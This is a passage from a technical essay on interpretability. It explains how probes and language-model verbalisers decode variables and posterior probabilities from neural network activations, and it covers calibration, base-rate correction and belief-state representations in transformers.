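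The original labels created the same problem as the toy activation. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The disc is black exactly when m equals t. A linear probe may recover both m and t but fail to compute whether they are equal, which a probe with a hidden layer can do.

So the activation did contain the colours, but the non-linear probe did part of the computation needed to extract them. When a non-linear probe succeeds and a linear one fails, it is worth looking for a related variable that the linear probe can read. If many such variables are tried, the best one needs testing on fresh data, just as the best layer does.

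### Language models as decoders

The most powerful decoders in use are language models, often called verbalisers, that describe activations in words. They can answer open-ended questions, so a researcher doesn't need a fixed list of labels. But they also contain a lot of information about the world from their training, so they may produce the answer themselves instead of reading it from the activations, just as a powerful decoder could solve the problem behind the "id" box's number.

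*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tests two methods for describing activations in words. Patchscopes takes the target model's activation at one token and inserts it into a second model, which can be a copy of the target, as the second model processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The second model's continuation is the description. This needs no extra training if the two models are the same. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of every token at one layer and trains the second model to answer questions about them.

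Li and colleagues first gave the second model the original text instead of the activations and tested it on six sets of questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, this text-only baseline averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a verbaliser has found anything the target model added to its input.

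They also tested whether a verbaliser could be recovering the text from the activations and then answering from its own knowledge. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations at layer 15 and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. This method scored 0.82 on the currency questions, against 0.78 for LIT using the same layer. It did worse than LIT on athletes' positions and sports, but matched or beat it on the other four sets. Most of the benchmark could therefore be solved this way, though the result doesn't prove that LIT does so.

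To test whether verbalisers can extract information from a target model, Li and colleagues trained the target on facts that the verbaliser lacked. These were in biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. When the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, verbalisers often answered correctly, but so did the text-only baseline on some attributes. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, the verbalisers' answers matched the stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. With entirely made-up names and attributes, the verbalisers and the baseline both scored zero.

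The activations did contain some of the missing information. Li and colleagues trained a logistic probe on 160 people from a larger version of the made-up dataset and tested it on 40 others. The probe chose the right attribute 25% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Both verbalisers still scored zero, even though Li and colleagues had first trained the LIT verbaliser on texts about the made-up people.

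The comparison favours the probe, which had about 2,600 labelled activations from this target and only had to choose from at most ten answers. The verbalisers had to produce the right answer as free text, and LIT was trained to read activations from other material. A verbaliser trained on activations about some of the made-up people might do better on the rest.

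## How does one estimate a posterior from an activation?

To estimate a posterior, a researcher fits a decoder that returns a probability for each value of the variable, then checks those probabilities against cases with known labels. The target is the true posterior, p(y|a). Bayes' rule shows what it depends on:

p(y|a) = p(a|y) p(y) / Σ p(a|y′) p(y′)

where the sum runs over all possible values y′. The likelihood, p(a|y), is how often cases with the value y produce this activation. The prior or base rate, p(y), is how common y is in the population of inputs. "Great service!" is probably sincere in an ordinary set of restaurant reviews and probably not in a collection of sarcastic ones, although the network computes the same activation both times.

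In an injective network, each activation comes from only one text, so the exact posterior given the activation equals the posterior given the whole text. When the question is whether a noun is plural, that posterior is nearly always 0 or 1. If a probe gives "cats" a probability of 0.8 of being plural, the 0.8 is therefore a limited decoder's approximation, q(y|a). But if 80% of the nouns to which the probe gives 0.8 are plural, then 0.8 is the correct posterior for somebody who sees only the probe's output.

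### Fitting the posterior directly

The direct method is to choose a decoder family and minimise cross-entropy on labelled activations. For two values this is logistic regression. For more values, the decoder computes a score z for each one, again a weighted sum plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

q(k|a) = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses a regression of this kind to turn a probe's scores into probabilities that a statement is true, false or neither.

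For a continuous variable, one needs to estimate a probability density, because a single predicted number doesn't show how wrong it might be. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the length in tokens of a language model's answer from only the activations at the end of the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, the average error was 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always guessing the median. No probe could have reduced this error to zero, because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. When Merzouk and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt, the lengths differed from their median by 30 to 35 tokens on average, depending on the method of calculation.

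The probe returned only a point estimate, but a normal distribution centred on that estimate would give a simple density. If the errors were normal, an average error of 42.3 tokens would imply a standard deviation of about 53, so a prediction of 150 tokens would have a 95% range of roughly 46 to 254. A better decoder would also predict the standard deviation, since the length is less certain for some prompts than others. A normal distribution can give some probability to negative lengths. Dividing the possible lengths into ranges and using a softmax over them would avoid this.

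### Modelling the activations and applying Bayes' rule

The other method models how each class produces activations:

1. For each value of the variable, calculate the mean and covariance of its training activations, which together specify a Gaussian distribution.
2. Estimate how common each value is.
3. For a new activation, multiply its density under each Gaussian by that value's base rate, then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1.

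Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) used this method in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* to find which coordinates of BERT and fastText vectors carry information about properties such as tense and number in 36 languages. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 coordinates one at a time, and retraining a neural-network probe for every candidate, would require training about 38,400 probes for each property. A Gaussian needs only one fit, because deleting entries from its mean and covariance gives the Gaussian for the remaining coordinates. About 35 coordinates were enough to recover most of the information the method could find in BERT, and about 10 were enough in fastText.

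The disadvantage is that the decoder has to model the activations as well as the label. A covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has 295,296 distinct entries, and the fitted Gaussian is degenerate when there are fewer examples than coordinates. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues prevented this with a prior over the means and covariances. They also acknowledge that the activations are unlikely to be Gaussian. Beyond a certain number of coordinates, adding more lowered their estimate of the mutual information, although the true value can't fall. The estimate was still a valid lower bound.

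### Why Gaussian classes lead to logistic regression

The two methods agree when both classes are Gaussian and have the same covariance matrix Σ. Let their means be μ₁ and μ₀, and let π be the base rate of class 1. The logarithm of the posterior odds is

ln [p(1|a) / p(0|a)] = ln [π / (1 − π)] − ½(a − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ₁) + ½(a − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ₀)

Expanding the brackets gives the term aᵀΣ⁻¹a twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. The rest is linear in a, and the log odds are w·a + c with

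w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

c = ln [π / (1 − π)] − ½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀)

Log odds of z correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which is the formula for logistic regression. *Classic machine learning methods* (2023) gives the same derivation for any number of classes, with one weighted sum per class.

The true posterior then belongs to the logistic family. Since no decoder has a lower cross-entropy than the true posterior, logistic regression with unlimited data and unrestricted weights finds the same w and c. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) covers the case where the means are θ and −θ, which gives weights of 2Σ⁻¹θ. A penalty on large weights, which most published probes include, generally shrinks w and can change its direction. If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms don't cancel and the boundary between the classes is curved.

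A still simpler probe ignores the covariance and uses μ₁ − μ₀ as its weights. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested it on 500 medical questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. It matched logistic regression at telling right answers from wrong ones in four language models, and a probe with a hidden layer did not do meaningfully better. But they compared the probes by AUROC, which depends only on how a probe ranks the answers, so two probes can have the same AUROC and give very different probabilities.

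### The base rate

Suppose a probe reduces each activation to one number, which has a mean of +1 in the positive class, a mean of −1 in the negative class and a variance of 1 in both. For an observed value of 2, the likelihood ratio is

e^(−(2 − 1)²/2) / e^(−(2 + 1)²/2) = e^(−0.5 + 4.5) = e⁴ ≈ 54.6

A value of 2 is therefore 54.6 times as likely in the positive class as in the negative one. Multiplying the prior odds by 54.6 gives the posterior odds.

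| Base rate of the positive class | Posterior for an observed value of 2 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.86 |
| 1% | 0.36 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 |

Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which amounts to a prior of 50%. If the real base rate is different, the correction is to replace the old prior odds with the new ones. For a probe whose training data had the base rate π₀, the corrected log odds are

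z_new = z − ln [π₀ / (1 − π₀)] + ln [π / (1 − π)]

In the example, z is 4, and the middle term is zero because the training data was balanced. With a base rate of 1%, the last term is −4.6, which changes only the constant c and brings z to −0.6 and the probability to 0.36.

Omitting the correction can make a good probe nearly useless as a source of probabilities. If 1% of cases are positive, the uncorrected probe in this example gives an average probability of 23% across all cases, and only about 5% of the cases it puts above 50% are positive.

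*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same correction for medical classifiers. The correction requires each class to produce the same distribution of activations as before, so that only the mix of classes has changed. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift and distinguishes it from covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the posterior for each input stays the same. Under covariate shift, changing the prior would make a correct posterior wrong. In a simulation where only the mix had changed, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) found that a classifier calibrated on the old mix was miscalibrated on the new one, and that the correction made its calibration nearly perfect.

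When the new base rate is unknown, a standard way to estimate it from unlabelled activations is to guess a base rate, correct the probe's probabilities for that guess, average them, and use the average as the next guess. This repeats until the guess and the average agree. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), which studies this kind of estimation, notes that classifiers are often overconfident and that their probabilities need calibration first.

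*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) gives an extreme case. It fitted probes on balanced data to predict whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question, then applied them where only 13% to 29% of moments were positive. In one test, a probe labelled 99.28% of moments as "ready". Choosing a new threshold with eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the accuracy gap between the old threshold and the best possible one. Where the data was still balanced, the same eight labels reduced accuracy.

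The paper attributes the whole gain to the base rate, but a change of base rate alone can't plausibly explain the 99.28%. With so few positives, the probe must have labelled at least 99% of the unready moments as ready. If it had done that on the balanced data too, its accuracy there would have been at most 50.5%. The activations within each class had probably changed as well, which one can detect with new labels but can't correct by changing the prior. Even with the best threshold, the probe was at most 2.8 percentage points more accurate than always answering "not ready", so accuracy was also a poor measure of how informative it was.

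### Calibration

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. This is a weaker requirement than finding the exact posterior. A probe that predicts the base rate for every activation is perfectly calibrated but provides no information.

Training can encourage calibration by using a proper scoring rule, which is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the decoder gives the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is one, because any departure from the true posterior adds a positive KL divergence. Another is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability q and a label of 0 or 1. If the true probability is p, the expected Brier score is

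p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest at q = p. Accuracy, which ignores how confident the probe is, isn't a proper scoring rule in this sense.

To check calibration, researchers sort the predictions into bins, for example 0.7 to 0.8, and plot the average prediction in each bin against the fraction of positives. For a calibrated probe, this reliability curve follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If half of a probe's predictions fall in a bin that averages 0.9 but only 70% of those examples are positive, and the other half are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is 0.1.

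Raw probes can do badly on this measure. Mishra and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.341. The probes probably overfit, since they were trained on 800 examples and each of the four models' activations had more coordinates than that. More flexible probes can be worse. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, with 600 training examples, probes with one or two hidden layers had substantially higher calibration error than linear ones in every domain it tested.

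Recalibration fits a small function from the probe's score to a better probability, using labelled examples that played no part in training the probe:

- **Temperature scaling** divides the log odds by a constant T. A T above 1 makes every probability less extreme.
- **Platt scaling**, in its usual form, multiplies the log odds by one constant and adds another. The added constant can also correct a wrong base rate, which temperature scaling can't do because it leaves 0.5 unchanged.
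- **Isotonic regression** fits any step function that never decreases as the score rises. It is more flexible and needs more data.

In Mishra and colleagues' study, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE to 0.135 and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.234. They fitted each recalibration on only 100 examples and tested it on another 100. If 100 test predictions were spread evenly over ten bins, sampling error alone would give even a perfectly calibrated probe an ECE of about 0.1. Much of the 0.135 left after Platt scaling could therefore be sampling error.

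*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) trained linear probes with the Brier score on over 20,000 examples to predict whether a language model that compares two answers has picked the better one. For Llama 70B on questions with objectively correct answers, the probe's expected calibration error was 0.025, compared with 0.131 for the model's stated confidence. The probes also did better than stated confidence on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons not used in training. On RewardBench, where the judges are right more often, the probes' probabilities were too low, and stated confidence was better calibrated for all six of the main models. A higher base rate of correct verdicts would produce this pattern, although the types of question also changed.

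Calibration also depends on the source of the labels. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that its probes mostly underestimated the stakes of conversations, but it compared the probes' estimates with the judgements of another language model, GPT-4o. A probe that matched those judgements perfectly would have learned to predict which conversations GPT-4o rates as high-stakes.

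### How recalibration improves the information bound

Let S be the probe's score. The lower bound on mutual information from the probe's cross-entropy can be written as

H(Y) − cross-entropy = I(Y;S) − E[KL(p(y|S) ‖ q(y|S))]

The last term measures miscalibration. Perfect recalibration removes it and raises the bound to I(Y;S), the mutual information between the label and the score. Recalibration can't recover information lost when the probe reduced the activation to a score.

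In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with means of +1 and −1 and equal base rates, the correct log odds are twice the observed value. A probe that uses these log odds has a cross-entropy of 0.51 bits and proves 0.49 bits of information. If overfitting makes the probe's weights three times too large, its accuracy is still 84%, but its cross-entropy rises to 0.82 bits and it proves only 0.18 bits. Temperature scaling with T = 3 restores the full 0.49 bits.

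### Uncertainty about the label and about the probe

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the label is unpredictable from the activation, or that the probe has seen too few examples. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku et al., 2023) illustrates the difference with olives. About 60% of people say an olive is a fruit, and more examples of fruit won't resolve the disagreement. But if somebody points at an olive in a martini glass and calls it a "blicket", we don't know whether an olive on a tree is also a blicket, and we might find out from a few more examples.

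A Bayesian probe handles this by keeping many sets of weights, in proportion to how plausible each is given the training data D, and averaging their predictions:

p(y|a, D) = ∫ p(y|a, w) p(w|D) dw

Suppose two linear probes are equally plausible and give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is uncertainty about which probe is right. If both probes give 0.5, the average is the same, but none of the uncertainty is about which probe is right.

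Wang and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Theirs is equivalent to a distribution over linear functions of suitably scaled activations. Each labelled example changes the predictions most for activations that point in a similar direction. In one demonstration, they showed an image model a photograph of a rabbit and estimated the probability that it belonged to an undefined class. After one positive example, another rabbit, the probability was 0.96. Adding a dog as a negative example lowered it to 0.6, and then adding a second example rabbit, also labelled negative, lowered it to 0.37.

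They compared the Gaussian process with 100 ordinary linear probes, each trained on a random resample of the same examples. They randomly relabelled half of the positive examples as negative, so the correct probability for those cases was 0.5. With eight or more examples, the averaged linear probes gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, while the Gaussian process gave probabilities around 0.5. The Gaussian process's probability still isn't enough on its own. It gave the tree olive a 91% chance of being a blicket, and only its separate confidence measure showed how little evidence this was based on.

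Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, use the same kind of observer to define information itself. Their observer starts with a prior over decoders, sees N labelled examples and updates its beliefs. Bayesian mutual information is the resulting drop in cross-entropy when the observer can also see the activation:

I_θ(A→Y | D) = H_θ(Y | D) − H_θ(Y | A, D)

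Both terms are cross-entropies, which score the observer's beliefs against the true distribution. With unlimited data, and under some technical conditions, their difference approaches mutual information if the family of decoders contains the true posterior, and usable information if it doesn't. With limited data, the difference can be negative. Suppose A and Y are independent fair coin flips, but an observer initially believes they match two times out of three. Seeing A raises the observer's cross-entropy for Y from 1 bit to 1.085 bits, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits.

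The data processing inequality doesn't apply to this quantity, so a network can increase the information available to such an observer. The quantity therefore avoids the conclusion of Pimentel's earlier paper that BERT's activations are exactly as informative as the sentence. It also relates ease of extraction to how many examples an observer needs, much as Voita and Titov's online code does, but its value doesn't keep growing with the dataset.

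Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on 50 dataset sizes, from one example to a whole collection of annotated text. For parts of speech in English, random word vectors needed far more data than fastText's vectors, but provided nearly as much information on the largest datasets, as one would expect if both simply identify the word. For grammatical relations, the activations of BERT and similar models provided negative information when examples were scarce, because the probes overfitted, while fastText's vectors already helped. However, Pimentel and Cotterell approximated the observer by its single most probable probe instead of averaging over all probes. Averaging usually makes predictions less extreme, so a fully Bayesian observer might have lost less information.

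### Working back to the inputs

All of these methods require somebody to choose the variable in advance. Another approach is to find the inputs that could have produced an activation and see what they have in common. In principle this also gives the posterior, since

p(y|a) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|a)

where the sum runs over all inputs x. Wu, Goodman and Ermon (2021), in *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*, define the set of inputs that give a particular activation and train a generative model to sample from it approximately. They trained the generative model and the network together, so the network learned to produce activations that are easy to invert. Their results therefore don't show how easily one could invert an ordinary network.

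Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, leave the network unchanged. Because different inputs rarely give exactly the same activation, they look for inputs whose activations are within a distance ε of the observed one. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a second network to reconstruct inputs from activations.
2. Give it the observed activation and let it generate many candidate inputs.
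3. Run each candidate through the original network, measure how far its activation is from the observed one, and compare the candidates inside and outside the threshold.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a two-layer transformer that counts letters. Given a string of letters, a separator and a target letter, it has to predict how often the target occurs in the string. It was right 99.53% of the time. They examined an input in which "g" occurred three times, using a threshold of 10% of the activation's length.

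In the first layer, after attention but before the multi-layer perceptron, the activation at the target letter was close to those of other inputs with the target "g", some with three g's and others with four. After the multi-layer perceptron, only inputs with three g's were within the threshold. The perceptron can't have added information about the count, but it moved activations with different counts further apart. In the second layer, the network copied the count to the position where it makes its prediction. Inputs with three c's or three m's were now within the threshold too, so the activation still carried the count but had mostly lost the identity of the letter. Huang and colleagues confirmed this path by replacing activations along it and watching the prediction change.

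The threshold determines how much detail counts as information. For another input to the same network, a small threshold left only inputs with a count of five, a target of "t" or "m" and a similar length. With a larger threshold, the remaining inputs still had a count of five and a similar length, but their targets included other letters. In effect, a positive threshold gives the posterior for an observer who can measure activations only to a certain precision.

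A threshold that is too small can make trivial differences look important. In a network that adds three-digit numbers, the inputs whose activations at the plus sign were closest to a particular one shared the first two digits of the first number. But the largest distance between two activations at that position was 0.0184 relative to the activation's length, so the usual threshold of 0.1 included every possible input. Replacing the activation with its average had almost no effect on the network's answers.

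The estimate also depends on how the inputs are sampled. The second network learns to recover the exact input, so its ordinary samples are too similar to each other. Huang and colleagues vary them by adding noise to the activation and raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. They then often select the samples for display so that 60% to 80% are within the threshold. The displayed samples are useful for forming hypotheses, but the fraction of them with some property isn't that property's posterior probability. To estimate the posterior, one would have to keep all the samples within the threshold and weight each by p(x)/r(x), where p(x) is the input's frequency in the population and r(x) is the probability that the sampler generates it.

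If the sampler never produces some kinds of input, weighting can't correct for their absence, and the activation will seem more specific than it is. For the addition task, Huang and colleagues could check every possible input, and they found that the sampler wasn't disproportionately unlikely to generate any of those with activations near the observed one. Ordinary text has far too many possible inputs to check, so they recommend constructing counterexamples. If every sample mentions John, for instance, one can write similar sentences about Mary and test whether their activations also fall within the threshold.

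## Is a decoded probability the network's own estimate?

A decoded probability need not be the network's own estimate. When a probe trained on labels gives a review a 70% chance of being sincere, 70% is how confident an observer should be in the review's sincerity after seeing the probe's output. The network may not have computed any probability of sincerity. Similarly, a forecaster can use a barometer reading to estimate a 70% chance of rain, although the barometer measures only air pressure.

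The forecaster's 70% is an observer's posterior. A represented posterior is one that the network itself has computed and encoded in its activation. Neuroscientists make the same distinction. Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024) note in *How Does the Brain Compute with Probabilities?* that even the retina contains probabilistic information, because one can always apply Bayes' rule to its activity. They say that neurons represent a distribution only if some mapping links their activity to distributions and the brain's later computations follow the rules of probability under that mapping.

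Labels alone can't show that a probe has found a represented posterior, because even a perfectly calibrated probe can give every input the wrong probability. Detecting this requires the correct posteriors, so researchers use them as the probe's targets. With unlimited data, using them instead of labels wouldn't change the fitted weights, because the average label for an input is its posterior. But it lets researchers check the probe's output for each input. This check requires knowing the process that generated the data.

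### A process with a known posterior

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a hidden Markov model called Mess3. A hidden Markov model moves at random among hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. Mess3 has three states, which mostly emit A, B and C respectively. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits its most likely letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

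An ideal observer knows these numbers but sees only the letters. The observer's posterior over the hidden states is called a belief state. If η is the current belief, written as a row of three probabilities, then the belief after seeing a letter x is

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**)

where T^(x) is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

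| Letters seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about a different state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal because the observer repeatedly applies the same three updates.

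Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations to predict the next letter, without giving it the hidden states. They then ran every possible sequence of up to ten letters through it, calculated the correct belief at each position, and fitted a linear regression to predict those beliefs from the last layer's activations. The regression's outputs reproduced the fractal.

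A regression fitted on 20% of the data still recovered the fractal on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone didn't produce it. When the beliefs were shuffled among the sequences, the regression placed every activation near the centre of the triangle, so the regression couldn't have imposed the fractal on arbitrary activations.

In Mess3, the correct probabilities for the next letter determine the belief, so a network that predicts well has to compute something equivalent to the belief. Shai and colleagues therefore tried a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Its ideal observer has 36 possible beliefs, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next bit. The distances between the decoded beliefs closely matched the distances between the correct ones (R² of 0.95), but not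 the distances between next-bit predictions (0.31). The transformer had kept distinctions that matter only for later bits. However, the regression worked only when it used the activations of all layers together, which gave it several times as many input coordinates as a single layer would.

### How much could the regression have computed?

If an activation still contains the input, a flexible decoder can apply the update formula itself. Linear regression can't do this exactly, but on Mess3 it gets close. The best weighted sum of the raw letters explains more than 99% of the variance in the correct posterior after two letters, and 97% after three. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that the transformer computed the posterior. The size of the remaining error is more informative. For three letters, the mean squared error is about 0.0045 for the regression from raw letters and about 0.0004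 for Shai and colleagues' regression from activations. The two figures average over different sequences, but the gap suggests that the transformer had done most of the non-linear computation.

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 processes. They avoided the problem by using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, instead of fitting a probe to the beliefs. The analysis is never given the correct posteriors, so it can't learn to compute them. The main directions showed the belief fractal after the multi-layer perceptron, and a different fractal between attention and the perceptron.

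Piotrowski and colleagues explain the earlier fractal by what attention can do in one step. It adds up contributions from the earlier letters, and each contribution depends on one letter only. The best estimate of this kind starts from the base rates and corrects them separately for each letter:

P(S) + Σ [P(S | letter) − P(S)]

Here S is the current hidden state, and the sum runs over the letters seen so far. Adding separate corrections isn't the same as Bayesian updating, and with the numbers in the table above, it would give state A a "probability" of 1.29 after AA, where the correct value is 0.975. The perceptron then transforms this pattern into the correct one.

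The theory also predicts how the network does this. A letter's influence should be multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, where x is the probability of moving to each other state, and the attention weights faded at about that rate. If x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so the influence alternates in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so one attention head shouldn't be enough. On such processes, transformers with a single head predicted worse and formed an incomplete version of the fractal, and adding a second head fixed both problems. There would be no reason to expect these results if the posterior existed only in the researchers' decoder.

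In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variance in the activations the beliefs account for. They combined five independent hidden processes into one stream of tokens. Tracking a separate belief about each process takes 10 dimensions, while tracking a joint belief about all five takes 242. Covering 95% of the variance took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after, so the separate beliefs accounted for nearly all of it in the trained network. This is much stronger evidence than decodability alone, although the remaining 5% could still identify the input.

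They then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that separate beliefs no longer gave the correct posterior. The transformers still used about 10 dimensions early in training, and added more later only if the noise was strong enough. A network can therefore represent an incorrect posterior, and a probe's error against the correct one may come partly from the network rather than the probe.

A network can also represent something other than a distribution over hidden states. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and recurrent networks on a process that a single quantum bit can generate but no finite-state hidden Markov model can. The networks ran on ordinary computers, yet their activations mapped linearly onto the states of that quantum bit. The fit was much worse for randomly initialised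 networks. More generally, these trained networks encode a summary of what the past implies about the future. For processes like Mess3, this summary consists of probabilities of hidden states.

### Belief states in language models

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, put sequences from hidden Markov models into the prompts of Qwen-3-1.7B, a model trained on ordinary text. A linear probe given enough directions recovered the ideal observer's belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards, including a noisy version of the fractal. Yet Dai and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't update a belief step by step as the ideal observer does. A rule that uses only the last few symbols better matched the model's predictions and its responses when they altered its activations. This rule and step-by-step updating give similar answers on many sequences, so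 recovering the ideal observer's belief accurately isn't enough to show which one the network uses.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) illustrates the same difficulty in text closer to English. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. The active direction was the hidden state, and it changed to one of its two neighbours about every 20 tokens. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text and fitted a regression from its activations to the ideal observer's posterior. The R² was 0.49, and the state with the highest decoded value was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

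But a control transformer reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. It was trained on text with the same eight directions, but in which the state could jump to any other state instead of only to a neighbour. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the traces that each direction leaves in the text, and only the 0.08 difference between the two transformers reflects what was learned about the ring. The two scored the same before the first change of state, where information about the ring doesn't help.

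With larger models, it is also easy to mistake one distribution for another. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched that distribution. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, the predictions moved quickly to the new mean but became more spread out, and the spread took about 300 tokens to return to its earlier level. The model computes this distribution over the next number, since it is the model's output. Sarfati and colleagues also describe the activations as encoding a posterior over the mean. However, they trained their probes to classify activations using the true mean as the label. The probes' accuracy of up to 0.99 therefore shows that the mean can be decoded, but not that the activations encode how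 uncertain the mean is.

For ordinary text, nobody knows the correct posterior. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, then tested whether position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature in the group. Five of 13 candidate groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. Levinson calls this preliminary evidence. Several features could also predict better than one for reasons unrelated to probabilities.

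### Does the input have to disappear?

In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) propose a stricter test, in which a network represents a posterior only if probes can decode the posterior from its activations but can't decode the input. They use the term "readout fallacy" for concluding from the first condition alone that the network computes probabilities.

One example is a 2017 experiment by Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma. They trained a network to estimate a quantity from two noisy cues, froze it, and connected its hidden layer to a larger network that also received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally, which requires information about how reliable the first two are, so the hidden layer seemed to represent uncertainty. But the larger network could have done just as well if the trained network had been replaced by a "copycat" that simply passed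 on the first two cues.

Kalburge and Lengyel trained networks on three tasks for which they could calculate the correct posterior. In two of the tasks, simulated neurons provided cues whose reliability varied from trial to trial, and the network estimated either one quantity from two cues or the sum of two quantities. In the third, a recurrent network tracked a moving value through noisy measurements. For each network, they trained one flexible probe to output the correct posterior and another to reconstruct the input. They compared the results with those from a copycat network and a network built to encode only the posterior.

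In the first two tasks, the posterior was decodable, but the networks mostly kept at least as much of the input as the copycat did. When the test cues were more reliable than any in training, some networks had roughly the right average but a fixed uncertainty. The recurrent networks discarded older measurements to some extent, but much less than an ideal tracker would, and their posteriors were harder to decode than those of either comparison network. Even recurrent networks with only five hidden units failed the test. *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), a shorter study of the first two tasks, reports similar failures at three scales of initial weights.

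Taken literally, the criterion is too strict for transformers. By the injectivity theorem, the activation at the last token almost always determines the whole text, so an unlimited decoder could recover the input even if the activation also contained a perfect posterior. Kalburge and Lengyel measure only what their trained probes can recover, so their conclusion depends on the decoder family, as usable information does. Keeping the input is also useful for a language model, which might need to repeat a name from several pages earlier.

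Kalburge and Lengyel require compression only of a specific circuit, not of a whole brain or pathway. They also define a "weak" probabilistic representation, in which a linear readout gives the posterior and ignores everything else. This weak definition suits transformers better, and the Mess3 results come close to meeting it. Applying it still requires a comparison with the input, because in the task with one quantity and two cues, a linear readout of the copycat's activity gives the logarithm of the posterior. In the task with a sum, the posterior was easier to read linearly from the trained networks than from the copycat. But the gap between linear and flexible probes was no smaller in trained networks than in untrained ones, so training hadn't clearly helped.

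A failed test may also mean that the probe was designed for the wrong code. Haefner and colleagues compare several proposals for how neurons could encode a probability distribution. In a probabilistic population code, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity gives the logarithm of the probability. In a sampling code, the activity at each moment is one random draw from the distribution, and the uncertainty appears only as variation over time. A probe applied to a single moment of a sampling code would therefore recover one possible value but not its uncertainty.

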